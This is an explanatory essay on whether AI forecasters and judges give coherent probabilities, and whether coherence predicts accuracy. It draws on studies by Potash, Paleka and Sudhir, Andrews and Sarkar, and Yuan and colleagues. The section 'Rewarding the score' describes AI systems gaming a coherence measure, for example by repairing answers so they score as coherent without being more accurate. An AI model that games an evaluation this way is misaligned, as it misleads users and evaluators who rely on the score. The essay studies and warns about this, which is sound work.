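Newer models pass the simplest checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When a model gave probabilities to a set of exclusive possibilities in separate sessions, they typically summed to within 0.02 of one.

Potash also tested a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one question, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how many of each source's past reports were correct. One of the sources, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant then has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

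0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model. Near 50%, these gaps are about 2 and 9 percentage points. The gaps were largest when the question gave evidence in words such as "usually" and asked for the probability that several claims were all true.

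Andrews and Sarkar found much larger differences among 15 models. They showed each model a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. On average, the largest change needed in any answer to make the set coherent was at most 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

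Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more coherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, and that common methods of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Paleka and Sudhir tested forecasters built from eight models from 2024, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They took one set of questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another from news articles. A language model wrote related questions to test ten rules of consistency. The forecasters answered every question separately, and the researchers compared their inconsistency with their Brier scores on the original questions. They left out forecasters that scored worse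 than 0.25, since very weak models would have made the link between the two look stronger.

Forecasters that were more inconsistent overall tended to have worse Brier scores. When Paleka and Sudhir measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, the correlation was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With a second measure, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. These figures are imprecise. Even with 16 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.66 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.87, and these forecasters were not independent, because several used the same model.

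The link between coherence and accuracy may also reflect general ability. Paleka and Sudhir compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that doesn't test forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, so choosing a forecaster by its exam results would have worked almost as well as choosing by the first measure of inconsistency.

In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score correlated at 0.91. But the Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. The questions also gave little advantage to models that knew more about individual stocks. If returns follow a bell curve with the stock's usual spread, a judge who knows only that curve can expect a score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The ranking may therefore mostly show which models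 applied such a curve properly.

Some of the correlation is also automatic, because incoherent answers contain error that repair would remove. By the dominance theorem, repair would lower Mistral Small 3.2's average Brier score by at least 0.0028, while the models' average scores span a range of 0.019.

Potash's questions have exact answers, so they give a clearer comparison. The table shows each model's average incoherence and average error in log-odds. "Persistent incoherence" is the estimated typical gap that remains after allowing for random changes when Potash reworded the question.

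| Model | Average incoherence | Persistent incoherence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Average incoherence and error have a high rank correlation, about 0.85, but there are only seven models. The correlation is about 0.68 when persistent incoherence is used instead of average incoherence. Gemini and GLM have the same average incoherence, but Gemini's average error is much larger.

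### Does repairing or weighting AI judges help?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of repair. It used a forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that searches the web before answering. For each question from a public benchmark, another model wrote related questions about the event not happening, a chain of broader and narrower events and, where possible, a set of alternatives. The forecaster answered the original and related questions separately. Moving its answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%.

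The dominance theorem doesn't guarantee this gain, because it applies to the total score across all the related questions, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question.

Asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers improved accuracy more than repair did, lowering the Brier score by 6.6%. Yuan and colleagues achieved the largest reduction, 9.3%, by training a small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities together. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%, about the same as with ordinary repair. The reasoning seems to help because it contains evidence about which of two conflicting answers is better, whereas repair treats them equally.

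Paleka and Sudhir had less success with an earlier system that generated related questions and adjusted the answers so that no one could bet against them for a guaranteed profit. The system used GPT-4o mini, and the adjustments did not reliably improve its accuracy. They also scored only the original question in each set.

Repair can also help a model report how confident it is in a factual answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), a model might give 60% to an actor's having been born in 1980 and, in a separate session, 60% to 1990. The paper's method has the model generate rival answers, adds up its confidence in all the answers, and divides each confidence by the total if the total exceeds 100%. If these were the only two answers, each would fall to 50%. Dividing by the total resembles the repair that Pettigrew's KL measure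 produces. The full method improved calibration on two sets of short factual questions, but half of its final score comes from how often the model repeats an answer, so repair alone may not account for the gain.

Nobody appears to have published a test of coherence weights on AI probability forecasts. The closest study is *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which eight small language models compared pairs of texts, such as two summaries of the same article. A judge contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The study's method jointly estimates a single ranking of the texts and a weight for each judge, without human ratings.

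On the summaries, judges with fewer contradictions got larger weights (correlation 0.90). The weights also correlated at 0.72 with each judge's agreement with human raters, although with only eight judges the true correlation could be almost anything above zero. Weighting raised the panel's agreement with the human raters from 49.4 to 50.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The best single judge scored 50.4, so the weighted panel's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which judge was best.

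Qian and colleagues fit one ranking to the whole panel, so a judge whose comparisons conflict with that ranking tends to lose weight even if it never contradicts itself. Their method is therefore not a pure test of coherence weighting, although they describe the weights as reflecting internal consistency instead of agreement with the majority.

### Reading probabilities from inside a model

Hess and Levine suggest a different use of coherence. A model's written answers can change with small changes in the prompt, so they propose reading probabilities from its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their starting point is a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues. It trains a probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a probability, by giving it a statement and its denial. If the probe gives them probabilities q and r, training minimizes

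(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)².

The first term measures incoherence and equals 2ι². The second penalizes indecision, since a probe that always output 50% would otherwise get a perfect score.

Swapping q and r leaves the formula unchanged. A probe that gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one scores exactly the same as a probe that does the reverse, so someone still has to find out which kind the probe is. Adding related events, as Hess and Levine propose, can help. The correct answers for Armstrong, Aldrin and "Armstrong or Aldrin" are 1, 0 and 1. Reversing them gives 0, 1 and 0, which breaks additivity.

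Hess and Levine also propose training several probes on different parts of the model and with different wordings. If the probes cannot be made to agree, the model may have no settled probability for the statement, or the probes may have picked up the wrong features. Hess and Levine don't test the idea on a language model, and their worked example combines two methods of guessing a missing letter in a word.

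*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports success with a related method that imposes the rules of probability on a model's internal representations. The method worked better for models whose written answers were more coherent, so an incoherent model's internal representations may also be less useful. Outside users can't apply such methods to models whose developers keep these representations private.

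### Do the conditions for weighting people hold for AI?

The experiments on people suggest that coherence weighting works well under five conditions: some judges know the answer, judges differ in coherence, coherence is hard to achieve by habit, judges do not share the same errors, and they are not rewarded for their coherence scores. Nearly all the evidence comes from human judges, so applying these conditions to AI systems is an inference.

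Weighting failed on the tribe problem, probably because few or none of the analysts could solve it. Some of Potash's questions are more like Turtle Island, since they state every probability needed to calculate the answer. The models' average error on these was only 0.09 in log-odds. The rest describe the probabilities only in words such as "usually", so the models had to supply their own numbers, and their average error was 0.69. An organizer who can't check the answers may not be able to tell whether any of the judges can solve the problem.

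A coherence test can rank judges even on questions where none of them can know much about the answer. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. They could measure its incoherence (0.007 to 0.008 on their scale, compared with 0.002 for a return one day ahead), even though no judge could know much about that distant day beyond how far stocks usually move. Testing several models on such questions would rank them by coherence without showing which had predicted the return.

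AI judges differ in coherence, at least on hard enough questions. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. The differences within each group could easily be due to chance, so the test could separate strong models from weak ones but could not pick the best. Simple checks would be even less useful, because nearly all the models pass them.

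The differences may also depend on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made its answers significantly less coherent, and the worst made them about ten times as incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether such notes would change the models' ranking. A ministry would probably include a lot of background in its prompts, so a ranking based on bare questions might not apply.

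### Coherence by habit or arithmetic

Four Turtle Island participants got perfect coherence scores by always answering 50%. An AI system could do the same if the organizer checks only rules that this strategy satisfies. For each of Paleka and Sudhir's ten rules, the table shows the correlation between forecasters' violations, measured by guaranteed profit, and their Brier scores. A positive number means that forecasters who broke the rule more tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether always answering 50% satisfies the rule.

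| Rule | Platform questions | News questions | Satisfied by 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its denial sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| A is no more probable than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
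| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

The correlations average 0.41 on the platform questions and only 0.03 on the news questions for the seven rules that the habit satisfies. For the three rules that it breaks, they average 0.63 and 0.70. This fits with Karvetski and colleagues, who found that weighting people by coherence worked best without the complement rule. Cautious answers near 50% may explain part of the pattern, but two of the three rules also involve conditional probabilities, which may take more skill. Paleka and Sudhir did not design the study to test this comparison, so the pattern needs checking on new data.

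AI judges can also use arithmetic to make their answers coherent if they see the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its incoherence fell almost to zero. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with a weaker logical connection increased it.

Asking an AI judge related questions in separate sessions is like spacing them apart in the general-knowledge experiments, while asking them in a shared context is like grouping them together. In those experiments, weighting helped more when the related questions were far apart. If the same holds for AI, an organizer should measure coherence in separate sessions. Nobody seems to have tested whether coherence predicts an AI judge's accuracy better in separate sessions than in a shared one.

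Separation is easier to arrange with AI than with people, because a language model in a new session has no access to its earlier answers unless the system around it keeps a memory. The organizer would have to turn off any such memory and prevent an AI agent from saving notes for later sessions.

### Errors that models share

A panel of AI judges is less useful if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that the judges are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging n of them is then worth as much as averaging

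n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. With r = 0.5, ten judges are worth only 1.8 independent ones. Coherence weights can't restore what the panel has lost, because a mistake that every judge makes consistently doesn't affect anyone's score.

Repeated answers from one model can share nearly all their errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts on 95% of stock questions, so averaging the attempts barely improved its coherence. The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues used must have varied more, since averaging ten of its answers improved accuracy. It could search the web separately for each answer, so it may have found different evidence each time.

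The evidence is mixed on whether different models are incoherent in the same way. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern of incoherence in all four of their models, which came from two companies. Potash found no common direction among newer models. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give direct answers that were higher than their other answers implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. For each model, most of the persistent incoherence varied from question to question.

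Potash's result provides little evidence about shared false beliefs, because the questions used invented names and records to stop models from relying on memory. On real questions, models trained on much of the same text could all repeat the same false claim and still be perfectly coherent.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. If most of the judges consistently prefer longer texts, the combined ranking may have the same bias. They point out that without the true answers, nobody can distinguish a consistently biased majority from one that is right.

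### Rewarding the score

The students and analysts in the human experiments had little to gain from looking coherent. But if customers chose AI systems by their coherence scores, a company competing for users would have a reason to improve its system's score. The easiest way would be to repair the system's answers with CAP before showing them, since CAP reduces any judge's ι to zero, however little the judge knows.

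Asking each question in a separate session makes this harder, because the system can't see which answers have to be consistent. But it could generate related questions itself, as Paleka and Sudhir's adjusted forecaster did. That forecaster became more consistent on the rules it used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules. Paleka and Sudhir warn that developers who train models on consistency could likewise get better consistency scores without making better forecasts.

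An organizer could make the score harder to manipulate by choosing rules at random or by having another AI system search for contradictions. Paleka and Sudhir suggest both for training. Keeping the related questions secret would also help. These precautions can expose a system that has only learned to pass particular checks. They can't expose one that is coherent on every question but wrong.

### A warning sign or a ranking?

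Coherence is a cheap warning sign and is available immediately. Potash's test of 1,590 prompts cost $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for Grok, or about 0.25 to 4 cents per prompt. If a model's direct answer differs greatly from the one its other answers imply, at least one of the two must be far from the truth.

Within each of Potash's seven models, direct answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. For Grok, the average error was 0.24 in log-odds when the gap was 0.1 or less, and 1.15 when it was above 0.5. If the correct answer is 50%, these errors correspond to answers of 56% and 76%. Similarly, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that when a small model answered 1,000 trivia questions, its total confidence across ten candidate answers was higher on average for the questions it got wrong.

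A warning doesn't show which answer to correct. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the one implied by its other probabilities was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku, the figure was only 28%. An organizer would need questions with known answers to find out which of the two to prefer for a particular model.

Warnings also become less useful as models become more coherent. Gaps above 0.5 occurred in 25 of Gemini's 130 comparisons, and these accounted for about 44% of the total error in its direct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two such gaps, which accounted for less than 3% of its total error, so a warning triggered above 0.5 would have missed almost all of it.

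Using coherence to rank judges requires more than using it as a warning, because the ranking is only useful if judges with fewer contradictions are also more accurate on the questions that matter. In Potash's test, DeepSeek ranks third for average incoherence and fifth for persistent incoherence, but it was the second most accurate model. An organizer who couldn't check the answers couldn't tell which ranking to use.

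In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the most coherent methods were not the most accurate. Two methods removed every inconsistency the researchers measured. One was ordinary repair, which lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. The other used a language model without special training and raised the score by 4.0%, making the forecasts worse than the originals. The most accurate method removed only about 85% of the inconsistency, so choosing by coherence alone would have ranked it below both.
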